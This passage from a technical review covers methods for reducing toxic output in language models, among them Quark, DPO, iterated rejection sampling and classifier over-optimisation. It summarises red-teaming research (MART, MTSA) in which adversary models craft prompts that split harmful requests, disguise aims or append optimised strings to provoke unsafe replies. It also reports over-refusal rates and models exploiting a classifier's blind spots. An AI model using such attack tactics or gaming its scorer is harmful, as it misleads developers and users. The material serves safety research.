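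Results from arithmetic also transfer poorly because a toxicity classifier often rejects harmless text. Plain fine-tuning leaves that text out, whereas a method that learns from rejected samples trains the model to avoid it. In the earlier illustration with a cutoff of 0.5, 73% of the rejected completions were harmless, so most of the negative examples would be mislabeled. Developers who use rejected samples can reduce this problem by taking negative examples only from the texts with the highest toxicity scores.

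### Quark: learning from every score band

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) train the model on samples of every quality and label each one by quality, rather than discarding the bad samples or lowering their probability. The model learns to write both offensive and inoffensive text and to tell them apart. At generation time, they give it the label for the best samples.

The method has four steps:

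1. Sample completions of the training prompts from the original model, score them and store them in a data pool.
2. Sort the pool by score and divide it into five equal parts, called quantiles. Each quantile has its own marker, a new token added to the model's vocabulary.
3. Fine-tune on samples from all five quantiles, chosen with equal probability, with the matching marker placed before the prompt.
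4. Put the marker of the best quantile before each prompt, sample new completions, score them, add them to the pool and return to step 2.

The quantiles are relative to the pool's current contents, so a completion that starts in the best fifth may fall to a lower quantile as better ones are added to the growing pool.

Let r_k be the marker for quantile k and p₀ the original model. Quark maximises the average, over quantiles and samples, of

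ln p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β Σ_t KL(p₀(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x, r_k, y_<t)).

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning objective with the marker added. The second penalizes the trained model for moving away from the original, by comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at each position. This penalty becomes large if the trained model gives almost no probability to a token that was plausible under the original. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength, and Lu and colleagues used 0.05.

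They trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with Perspective as the scoring classifier. Training took 8,000 steps and about 100 GPU-hours, and included 16 sampling phases. They tested the model on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and compared it with PPO trained on the same reward. Output perplexity in the table measures how badly a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the generated text, so a high value suggests unnatural writing. Perplexity in earlier sections instead measured how well the trained model predicted real text.

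| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |

If every prompt carried the same risk, these toxicity probabilities would mean that about 2.9% of GPT-2's completions were offensive, compared with 0.18% of PPO's and 0.14% of Quark's. Both methods are therefore far better than the original model, and Quark is slightly better than PPO. Quark also used fewer parameters and less training time than PPO. On story prompts not used in training, Quark's toxicity probability was 0.018 and PPO's was 0.048.

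Lu and colleagues took GPT-2's toxicity scores from an earlier paper and scored their own models between January and May 2022, so changes to Perspective may account for a little of the improvement. The comparison with PPO is more reliable because they ran that method themselves. In both comparisons, Perspective supplied the training reward as well as the test scores, so the human ratings discussed in the section on overfitting are an important check.

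Quark's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, show what the lower quantiles contribute. Diversity in this table is the number of different three-word sequences relative to the length of the text. The results come from a separate validation set.

| Version | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
| Best quantile only, with its marker | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
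| Best quantile only, no markers | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.77 |
| All quantiles, samples only from the original model | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.80 |

Training only on the best quantile with its marker gave the lowest toxicity but much worse text. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the sequences in that quantile. The version without markers is closest to rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a best-fraction rule. Its toxicity probability was four times that of the full method, and its text was less natural and less varied. These results are direct evidence that discarding low-scoring samples has drawbacks for GPT-2.

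Quark's drawback is that the trained model also learns to produce offensive text on request. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the markers of the worst quantiles before releasing a model, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety. The method also requires a classifier with graded scores, because a pass/fail classifier would sort the samples into only two groups instead of five.

### Accepted and rejected samples as preference pairs

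A more common way to use rejected samples is to pair each with an accepted completion of the same prompt. Developers can then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). With y⁺ as the accepted completion and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

−ln σ(β ln [p_θ(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β ln [p_θ(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)]),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The loss falls when the accepted completion gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model.

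The DPO loss comes from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The optimal model gives each completion a probability proportional to p₀(y|x) exp(r/β). Solving for r expresses the reward in terms of the optimal and original models' probabilities. Substituting this into the reward-model formula for the probability that people prefer one completion to another gives the DPO loss, which doesn't require a separate reward model.

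If the reward is 1 for accepted text and 0 for rejected text, the ideal model multiplies the odds of accepted text by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so the ideal model is almost identical to p⁺, which is also the target of plain fine-tuning. The two methods differ mainly in how they approach that target with limited data.

DPO needs at least one accepted and one rejected completion for the same prompt. With K samples and an acceptance rate of α, the chance of getting both is 1 − α^K − (1 − α)^K. For K = 4, this is 88% at an acceptance rate of 50% but only 8% at 98%. DPO therefore trains mostly on prompts where the model is inconsistent. Most easy prompts, which would teach the model little, drop out, as do all prompts with no acceptable completion.

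The loss depends only on the accepted completion's probability relative to the rejected one's. With β = 0.1, doubling the accepted completion's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. Halving the accepted completion's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth lowers it by the same amount. Le Roux and colleagues note that the accepted completion can therefore become less likely during successful training. The lost probability moves to other text that nobody has scored.

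Plain DPO also treats all pairs alike, so a pair with toxicity scores of 0.49 and 0.51 counts as much as one with scores of 0.01 and 0.99. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) subtract an offset inside σ that grows with the difference between the scores, so the model has to learn a wider gap in probability for pairs whose scores are further apart. They compared the trade-off between toxicity and KL divergence across training runs. The offset version produced all of the best trade-offs with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and 57% of them with 10,000 pairs. Because a toxicity score measures the classifier's confidence and not the severity of the text, the offset has the most effect on pairs that the classifier separates with the most confidence.

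### Detoxification with preference pairs

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2 Medium to generate 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the model wrote the non-toxic continuation normally and the toxic one under a steering method that pushed it towards toxic text. After DPO on these pairs, the average toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

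Training hardly changed the model's parameters. The components that promote toxic words were still there, but training had shifted the model's internal activity so that they became active less often. Lee, Bai and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating those components.

Training on the same pairs also reduced toxic output in other languages and in larger models. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six multilingual models on the English pairs alone and tested them on toxic prompts in 17 languages. They fine-tuned all the parameters of the two smallest models and used adapters, small sets of added parameters, for the others.

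| Model | Training | Toxicity probability, before and after | Output perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All parameters | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All parameters | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Adapters | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapters | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Adapters | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 |
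| Aya-23 8B | Adapters | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 |

These figures are not comparable with Quark's, because Quark's test prompts were non-toxic. Part of the rise in perplexity also comes from the aim of the training. An abusive sentence naturally continues with more abuse, so a polite change of direction gets a worse fluency score from the model that measures perplexity.

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) use the pairs to change the model's internal states as well as its output probabilities. They train a small classifier to tell from these states whether a token belongs to a toxic or non-toxic continuation, and train the language model to make the classifier fail. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on non-toxic text close to the original's. On GPT-2 Small, the average toxicity score fell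 to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO.

### Pairs that the model builds itself

In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, the model collects pairs of toxic originals and clean rewrites as it generates text. It first writes freely and marks its own offensive expressions. The most frequent words in these expressions form a "signal list", usually 50 words long. For Llama 3.1 8B, the top five were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible".

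During generation, the software checks each new word against the list. If a word matches, the model judges whether the text so far is toxic. If so, the model rewrites the text and continues from the new version. With 20,000 prompts from ToxiGen, this produced about 6,000 to 19,000 pairs per model for DPO. The table compares the results with those from training on ParaDetox, a set of human-curated pairs.

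| Model | Toxic outputs, original | After ParaDetox | After own pairs | Perplexity, original and after own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 1.85 → 4.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 2.77 → 3.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 8.0% | 5.38 → 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 13.7% | 2.11 → 4.82 |

The models' own pairs worked better in every case. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall, and for Qwen2.5 it rose from 60.5% to 63.2%. Perplexity more than doubled for two of the four models, though *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* describes the effect on text quality as minor.

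Taking both the training and test prompts from ToxiGen favours the method. On ParaDetox prompts, training reduced Llama 3.2 3B's share of toxic outputs only from 9.2% to 7.3%. Another limitation is that the model never checks abuse that contains none of the words on the signal list. Building the pairs is also slow, taking 6.5 hours for 3,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B.

The rewriting prompt asks for positive language that focuses on growth, and one of its examples turns a remark that an idea is dumb into a suggestion that the idea needs refinement. Training on such pairs discourages blunt criticism as well as abuse.

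### Limiting damage to the model

Fine-tuning can make text less fluent or varied and can weaken unrelated abilities. Developers use four main methods to limit these effects, but each either leaves some offensive output or raises the cost of training.

A **KL penalty** discourages the model from producing unnatural text that scores well. Removing the penalty from Quark raised output perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3 but lowered toxicity probability from 0.035 to 0.031, so it had a modest effect on both measures. A rougher version, based only on the probabilities of the sampled tokens, did worse on both than no penalty. The penalty requires running the original model alongside the new one. It also pulls the model towards the behaviour that training is meant to change, so Sepahvand and colleagues apply it only to non-toxic text.

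Training for **few epochs** at a low learning rate (the size of each training step) keeps the model from memorising a small accepted set. Lee, Bai and colleagues stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, after about 6,000 of their 24,576 pairs. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* used one or two epochs. Stopping early saves computing time but leaves more of the offensive behaviour uncorrected. Li and colleagues tested five learning rates on mGPT and found that higher rates reduced toxicity more but made the text less fluent. SGEAT's largest model showed the same trade-off when training went from three epochs to five.

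**Adapters** limit how much of the model can change. In LoRA, a common design, developers freeze a weight matrix W and add the product of two narrow matrices, BA, training only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, they contain about 0.5 million in total, or 3% as many. Training needs less memory, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

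Training with adapters reduces toxicity less than training all of a model's parameters. Li and colleagues trained BLOOM 1.7B both ways for the same number of steps, and the version with adapters remained more toxic. Adapters did not reliably preserve variety either. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.78 to 0.66 in the output of Aya-23, which was trained with adapters, and from 0.83 to 0.81 in that of mGPT, which had all its parameters trained. The models differ in other ways, so this does not show that adapters caused the larger loss.

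**Mixing in ordinary data** gives the model continued practice in subjects and tasks that the accepted samples do not cover. If a share m of the training weight goes to ordinary text, the loss becomes

(1 − m) L_accepted + m L_ordinary.

A larger m preserves existing abilities better but weakens the correction. In the earlier example of such a mixture, 35% of completions remained unacceptable. Unfiltered web text also puts some abusive text back into training. For a chat model, answers to ordinary harmless requests are a safer choice, and they train it to answer instead of refusing.

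Other remedies for forgetting can work alongside rejection sampling. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) collected best-of-32 samples during training, then went back to the starting model and fine-tuned it on them with added remedies for forgetting. Keeping the samples lets developers compare several remedies without generating new samples each time. A fair comparison measures both offensive output and general ability, since a remedy that merely slows training will appear to protect the model.

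## Repeating the rounds: what later rounds add and when to stop

Later rounds help because fine-tuning doesn't fit its target perfectly, or because developers introduce new prompts, a stricter cutoff or a rule that ranks samples against each other. If neither applied, one round would be enough. In published experiments, most of the gain comes in the first two or three rounds.

### Why an identical second round adds nothing

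Suppose the threshold is fixed and, after the first round, the model exactly matches p⁺, the distribution of accepted samples. Everything it writes then passes, so the acceptance rate is 1. The second round's target is p⁺ again, and the change needed to reach it is −ln 1 = 0.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about when retraining stops changing a model. A person picks one of K samples, usually but not always the one with the highest score, and the model trains on the picks. Retraining leaves the model unchanged if and only if all the outputs it can produce have the same score. With a pass-or-fail score and a fixed cutoff, a perfect first round is enough to reach that state, because every output then passes.

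Real fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way toward the accepted samples. In the earlier illustration, half the samples passed and accepted samples had a weight of 0.3 in training, which cut the unacceptable share of the output from 50% to 35%. If each new round continues from the latest model and cuts the share by the same proportion, the share falls to 24.5%, then 17%, then 12%.

If each round instead starts from the original model, the result is 35% every time. Removing the rejected text from any of these models' output leaves p⁺, so every round fine-tunes the same model on the same target, with a weight of 0.3.

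The Quark ablation in the previous section is direct evidence that fresh samples help reduce offensive language. Toxicity probability was about five times as high when all the samples came from the original model.

Repeated rounds of sampling and fine-tuning can also change a model even when every sample passes the classifier. Ge and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both sampled mainly at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of 10% and its only alternative has 90%. In a model that exactly fits samples drawn at 0.7, the rarer token's probability falls to 4%, and after four such rounds it is about 0.01%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this loss.

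### How selection compounds

If each round keeps the better-scoring half of the completions for every prompt, then after the first round the model writes only what used to be the top half of its output. The second round keeps the better half of that, which is the top quarter of the original distribution. After four rounds, one-sixteenth remains, and the KL divergence from the original model is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. In general, keeping a fraction f for R rounds leaves f^R of the original distribution and gives a KL divergence of −R ln f.

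Best-of-K compounds faster. Let u again be the share of the original model's completions that score below a given one. The best of K samples scores below that point only if all K do, which has probability u^K. After one round, a single sample from the new model scores below that point with probability u^K, so the best of K new samples does with probability (u^K)^K = u^(K²). After R rounds the exponent is K^R. Four rounds of best-of-4 therefore give the same distribution as best-of-256 from the original model.

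| Rounds | Keeping the better half: share left | KL in nats | Best-of-4: equivalent K | Maximum KL in nats | Maximum win rate over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.39 | 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2.08 | 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 2.77 | 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use this equivalence to save computation. Best-of-256 in a single round takes 256 completions per prompt, while four rounds of best-of-4 take 16. They suggest a K as small as 2 at each step, partly because a large K magnifies errors in the estimated ranking.

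A model can change a lot over several rounds even when each round changes it only slightly. Each round of best-of-4 moves the model at most 0.64 nats from its predecessor, but after four rounds it can be 4.55 nats from the original, well over four times the limit for one round. Developers therefore need to compare each new model with the original as well as with the previous one.

The derivations assume that the model fits the selected samples exactly, that the classifier stays the same, that no two completions have the same score and that each prompt's completions are ranked separately. Incomplete fitting makes the real change smaller. Ranking a whole batch together makes the change uneven across prompts, because the prompts with the worst completions lose their examples first.

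Ties matter most when a judge only passes or fails each sample. If a share α of the original completions passes and best-of-K picks at random among those that pass, the share after R rounds is 1 − (1 − α)^(K^R). For a prompt where 5% of completions pass, best-of-4 raises the share to 19% after one round, 56% after two, 96% after three and almost 100% after four. Several rounds can therefore fix the model's output on a difficult prompt, even with perfect fitting. But in the early rounds, many of the training examples for that prompt are offensive, because often all four samples fail.

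### Where repeated selection ends

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the end point for a model that trains only on selected samples of its own output. They let the probability of picking a sample be proportional to exp(r), where r is its score. If each pick is from a very large number of samples, a round multiplies every completion's probability by exp(r), apart from a constant. After t rounds the distribution is proportional to

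p₀(y|x) exp(t r).

This is also the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1/t. Each extra round therefore corresponds to a smaller penalty for moving away from the original model. With eight rounds, the penalty is half what it is with four.

If the rounds continue indefinitely, the model converges to the original distribution restricted to its highest-scoring outputs. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove that repeated best-of-K converges to a model that no other model beats more than half the time on the reward model's score.

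With a pass-or-fail scorer, every output that passes gets the top score, so selection can in principle preserve the variety of acceptable text. Far fewer outputs share the top scores when toxicity is graded. The difference between 0.01 and 0.02 doesn't matter to a reader, but selection by rank will eventually remove the completion that scores 0.02. A fixed cutoff is therefore safer, provided that developers do not keep tightening it.

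A modest preference in selection can greatly reduce one kind of harmless completion over several rounds. Suppose two kinds are equally common, and selection favours one by three to two in every round. The other's share falls from 50% to 40% after the first round, then to 31%, 23% and 16% after the next three.

Ferbach and colleagues saw the same kind of drift in an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 and retrained the generator on them. When the score was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce almost only aeroplanes. They then scored each image by the classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognised, which is not designed to favour any class. The classes' shares of the output still became steadily more unequal, because the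 classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A toxicity classifier that is more certain about some harmless subjects than others could have the same effect on text.

The theory also explains why gains shrink. Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least an amount proportional to its variance. As the samples' scores become more similar, this variance falls and the guaranteed gain shrinks toward zero.

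### What a biased classifier does over many rounds

Convergence is only useful if the classifier is right. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in linear regression, where the true answer is known. A verifier takes the role of the scoring classifier. In each round, the model generates data points, the verifier keeps those close enough to its own estimate of the line, and the model refits to them. Because the refitted model adds fresh random noise to its next batch, some points fail in every round and the fit keeps changing.

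Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate differs from the truth. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the end point. At first, filtering reduces random error, so even a slightly biased verifier can improve the model in the early rounds, before the gains level off or reverse.

A one-dimensional example shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose the truth is 0, the verifier's estimate is −2, the model starts at 10, and each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's estimate. Over five rounds, the model moves to 4, 1, −0.5, −1.25 and about −1.6. It is closest to the truth after the third round. Each later round moves it further from the truth, even though the verifier scores it higher.

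In a text experiment, Yi and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model improved at first and then levelled off, while a copy that trained on unfiltered summaries stayed near its starting score. The filter compared each summary with a human-written reference, which no toxicity classifier can do, so the experiment gives little evidence about when a less reliable scorer would cause the gains to reverse. In an image experiment in the same paper, strong verifiers produced large gains over 40 rounds, while weak ones led to an early plateau or a decline.

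### Mixing in reference data

Adding text from outside the selection process limits the drift. Selection from K samples can multiply a completion's probability by at most K. Ferbach and colleagues use this to show that, if selected samples make up a share s of the training data in every round and s is below 1/K, the divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds

ln [(1 − s) / (1 − sK)].

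When K = 4 and selected samples make up one-sixth of the data, the limit is 0.92 nats, regardless of the number of rounds. Without reference data, four rounds of best-of-4 can reach 4.55 nats. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a mixture with two-thirds real images kept the class proportions roughly equal, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

This guarantee is too restrictive for detoxification if the reference data comes unfiltered from the original model. Five-sixths of the training text would then be as offensive as that model's output, so the offensive share could fall by at most one-sixth. Answers to ordinary harmless requests are safer reference data, as in a single round.

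Adding real data helps less when the scorer is consistently wrong. The 2025 paper *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* tested a case in which attackers changed 20% of the preference labels, and found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

Wei and colleagues point out that when a loop relies on people's judgements, the judges may change too. In their analysis, users' preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. Without reference data, the process can settle on any single output that starts with a large enough lead, but with enough reference data it always reaches the same mixed outcome. Their evidence is mathematical, supported by experiments on images and news text, and doesn't show that annotators' standards for offensive language drift in this way. Developers can guard against such drift by mixing old, already labelled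 texts into each new batch that annotators rate.

### MART: four rounds with new prompts

Ge and colleagues published safety results for every round of MART, their 2023 method in which two models train against each other. One model, the adversary, writes prompts intended to provoke the target, which is the model they wanted to make safer. Both started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned on about 3,900 examples of ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers had removed harmful material from these examples as far as the labels allowed.

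They also collected about 2,400 handwritten prompts, sorted by subject and style of attack, and set 752 of them aside for testing. The adversary first learned from pairs of the remaining prompts to write a new prompt similar to a given one. Each round then had four steps:

1. The adversary writes new prompts modelled on those that succeeded in the previous round.
2. The target answers them, and two reward models score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
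3. Prompts that drew an unsafe answer become training data for the adversary, each paired with the earlier prompt that inspired it.
4. Answers that exceed both the safety and the helpfulness cutoff become training data for the target, which continues from its latest version.

The safety reward model also scored the results, and an answer counted as a violation if its score was below 0.5. The table gives violation rates on the 752 test prompts, on 2,312 adversarial prompts from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, and on the adversary's new prompts.

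| Model | Own test prompts | Anthropic's prompts | Adversary's new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before MART | 31.4% | 26.7% | not reported |
| Round 1 | 15.4% | 15.1% | 29.7% |
| Round 2 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 31.9% |
| Round 3 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 20.3% |
| Round 4 | 4.8% | 6.9% | 10.2% |

The first round removed about half the violations on the project's own test. The fourth reduced them from 44 to 36 on that test's 752 prompts, and from 169 to 160 on Anthropic's 2,312 prompts. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that the fourth round helped.

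New prompts probably account for much of the gain in the middle rounds. In the second round, the adversary's success rate rose slightly even though the target had become safer on both fixed tests, so the adversary was still finding weaknesses. Ge and colleagues also tried other sources of prompts. An adversary that saw examples of successful attacks but received no further training provoked the fewest violations and barely improved the target. Adding automatically optimised strings of odd characters to the end of a prompt was the most effective attack in the first round, but it quickly lost its effect once the target was trained against it.

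The experiment ran short of useful training data in both the first and last rounds. In the first round, the model gave too few acceptable answers, and the safety instruction described earlier helped produce more. Ge and colleagues then dropped the instruction because it tended to make an already safer model overcautious. By the fourth round, only about 10% of the adversary's prompts still caused a violation, which left too few useful examples for another round, so they stopped. They suggest that further progress would require attacks from outside the loop, such as prompts written by human testers.

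Making the model safer also made it slightly less helpful. On 480 ordinary questions, the helpfulness score was 3% to 4% lower after the fourth round than after the first. The score barely changed on AlpacaEval, a public test of how well models follow instructions. All these scores come from reward models that also selected the training data. The section on overfitting compares the scores with human ratings.

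### MTSA: three rounds of whole conversations

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to conversations, in which a user can build up to a harmful request gradually. Before each message, the adversary, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes out its reasoning about the conversation so far. Its messages may state the opposite of its real aim, split a request into innocent-looking parts, assign roles or combine these tactics.

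In each of three rounds, the adversary pursued 600 harmful aims in conversations of up to five exchanges. The training data also included 1,000 harmless prompts per round. When the target gave a harmful reply, Guo and colleagues generated alternatives and continued the conversation from each. A reward model scored the endings for safety and helpfulness, and the best and worst continuations formed a training pair. A reply that is harmless by itself can therefore count as bad because of what follows it.

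Guo and colleagues also ran their own version of MART on the same models. The table gives their results for Zephyr 7B. The wrong-refusal rate comes from XSTest, a set of prompts for testing whether a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful.

| Round | Attacks that succeed, MTSA | Attacks that succeed, MART | Wrong refusals, MTSA | Wrong refusals, MART | AlpacaEval, MTSA | AlpacaEval, MART |
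|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% | 74.5% | 0.283 | 0.283 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| 1 | 42.5% | 61.5% | 0.246 | 0.242 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| 2 | 30.5% | 51.0% | 0.235 | 0.248 | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| 3 | 23.5% | 48.5% | 0.231 | 0.255 | 77.5 | 74.8 |

Gains again shrank from round to round. MTSA reduced the attack success rate by 32 percentage points in the first round, 12 in the second and 7 in the third. The attacks came from MTSA's own adversary, so the test favours the model trained against it, but the model also improved against other attackers. The success rate of one outside method, RedQueen, fell from 57.5% to 31.0%, 24.5% and then 19.5% over the three rounds.

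With MART, helpfulness declined in every round and wrong refusals rose gradually after the first. MTSA avoided most of this, plausibly because its training data included harmless prompts, though it also used a different training algorithm. Guo and colleagues write that MTSA raised the over-refusal rate by 5.62%, but the XSTest results in their table show a fall.

The test prompts in MTSA are requests for dangerous help, and those in MART cover a broad range of unsafe subjects. Both experiments show how quickly later rounds lose their value, but neither measures insults and slurs separately, so the best number of rounds for reducing offensive language could be different.

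### Restarting or continuing

After each round, developers can fine-tune the latest model again or return to the original and train it on the newest samples. Fine-tuning the latest model preserves both the corrections and the mistakes from earlier rounds. Restarting from the original prevents small parameter changes from accumulating, but the new training set must cover everything the model needs to learn.

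Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model in every round. They compared this with continuing from the previous round's model, using a version of PaLM 2 on programming problems. Both did about equally well on problems like those in training, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming test, so restarting preserved more general skill.

Another experiment compared several rounds with one large one. In mathematics, a single round with three times as many samples per problem gave 40.3% accuracy, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Samples from an improved model therefore helped slightly more than extra samples from the original. But on programming problems, the second round made the model worse on both tests. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests overfitting, and the programming set had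 only 2,342 problems, about a third as many as the mathematics set.

The model's solutions stayed more varied than the theory might suggest. After training, the mathematics model was more likely than the original to solve a problem at least once in K attempts, for every K that Singh and colleagues tried. If training had reduced its output to a few stock solutions, the original should have caught up at large K. Singh and colleagues ran only a few rounds, capped the number of solutions per problem and scored answers only as right or wrong, which all help to preserve variety.

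Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) provide stronger evidence for restarting in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of reinforcement learning on a 410-million-parameter model, retraining its small reward model each time and using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Restarting was the most reliable choice. Models that continued from the previous round often inherited behaviour that the small reward model scored highly but the large one scored poorly, and they failed to recover later. Averaging the parameters of the old and new starting points helped, but did not fix the worst cases. For most of the methods they tried, gains diminished after three rounds.

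These experiments concern mathematics, programming and general helpfulness, and Wolf and colleagues used a different training algorithm. Restarting is still the better default for detoxification, but if each round uses new prompts, the restarted model must also train on the accepted samples for the old prompts, or it will lose the corrections they produced. MART trained on only the latest prompts in each round, which was possible because its target model continued from the previous version.

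### When to stop

Developers should decide on stopping rules before the first round and save the model after each round, since the best version may not be the last. Four measurements are useful, all taken on prompts excluded from fine-tuning.

Yield, the share of samples that pass, is the easiest signal to track. When almost every sample passes, another round on the same prompts will change little. If few samples pass on difficult prompts, the model still needs correction there. The number of new failures that a prompt search finds is more informative than the acceptance rate on old prompts. After MART's fourth round, the violation rate was 4.8% on the fixed test, less than half the 10.2% rate on the adversary's latest prompts, so the fixed test alone understated the remaining problem. If new failures become rare, developers can try a different source of prompts once before they stop.

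To check whether a higher classifier score reflects a real improvement, people should compare completions from the new and previous models without knowing which model wrote each one. If they see no improvement while the score keeps rising, further rounds are fitting the model to the classifier, and developers should stop. Detecting gains in later rounds requires large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in offensive completions from 5% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, developers need ratings of about 6,700 completions from each model. If they have only a few hundred ratings and find no improvement, they can conclude only that any gain is small.

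Diversity should be compared with that of the original model at the same temperature and on the same prompts. Distinct-4, the measure of repetition in the SGEAT experiments, can be calculated for each prompt as well as across the whole output. The per-prompt score is useful because a model can use many different phrases overall and still give nearly the same reply each time to a particular prompt. Some decline in diversity is an acceptable result of removing abuse, so it helps to measure it on prompts whose original completions were almost all harmless. If diversity keeps falling on those prompts, the loop is discarding acceptable text.

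Wrong refusals matter most for chat models. Testing with harmless requests that mention sensitive subjects will reveal an increase in them that ordinary questions miss. In Guo and colleagues' run of MART, wrong refusals on Zephyr rose by only about half a percentage point per round after the first, too little to notice between two versions. A limit on the total increase since the original model, or since the best round so far, catches such a slow rise. If wrong refusals exceed the limit while the offensive rate is still falling, it is worth trying to add harmless requests to the next round before ending the loop.

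## Overfitting to the scoring classifier

A completion can score well because it is inoffensive or because the scoring classifier is wrong about it. Each round fine-tunes the model on both kinds of text, and the next round selects from the fine-tuned model's output. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps improving but human judgements of the text do not. In the published experiments, human raters agreed that detoxified models had become less offensive, but in the two cases that allow a direct comparison, their ratings improved less than the classifier's scores.

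### How selection favours the classifier's mistakes

The most obvious mistakes of this kind are missed insults that contain no offensive words. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) labelled 950 sentences from chatbot conversations and compared their labels with Perspective's scores. They marked "I don't know a single black person who is successful" as toxic, but Perspective did not. Perspective did flag a reply telling someone that a remark "just makes you look silly", which the researchers considered harmless. A loop with Perspective as its scorer would discard that reply and train on the racist sentence, which can make similar sentences more likely.

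The size of the problem depends on the acceptance rule. Suppose 1.6% of a model's completions are open insults, which the classifier always rejects, and another 0.4% are veiled insults, which it always passes. If the cutoff is fixed and the model fits the accepted samples exactly, one round removes the open insults but leaves the veiled ones. The true offensive rate falls by 80%, from 2% to 0.41%, while the rate measured by the classifier falls to zero. Further rounds change nothing because every completion now passes.

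Ranking can do more harm, and in the worst case the classifier gives the veiled insults better scores than any other text. Best-of-4 then picks an insult whenever one appears among the four samples, so their share rises from 0.4% to 1.6% after one round, 6.2% after two and 23% after three. By the second round the model is more offensive than at the start, yet its average toxicity score is still improving. Real classifiers are unlikely to give insults their best scores, but the example shows why always choosing the lowest score is riskier than accepting everything below a reasonable cutoff.

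### Classifier gains beside human gains

Three experiments described earlier included human ratings. MART and SGEAT allow a direct comparison between those ratings and classifier scores. The MART rows in the table give violation rates, and the SGEAT row gives the average toxicity of each prompt's worst completion.

| Test | Classifier, before and after | Fall | People, before and after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
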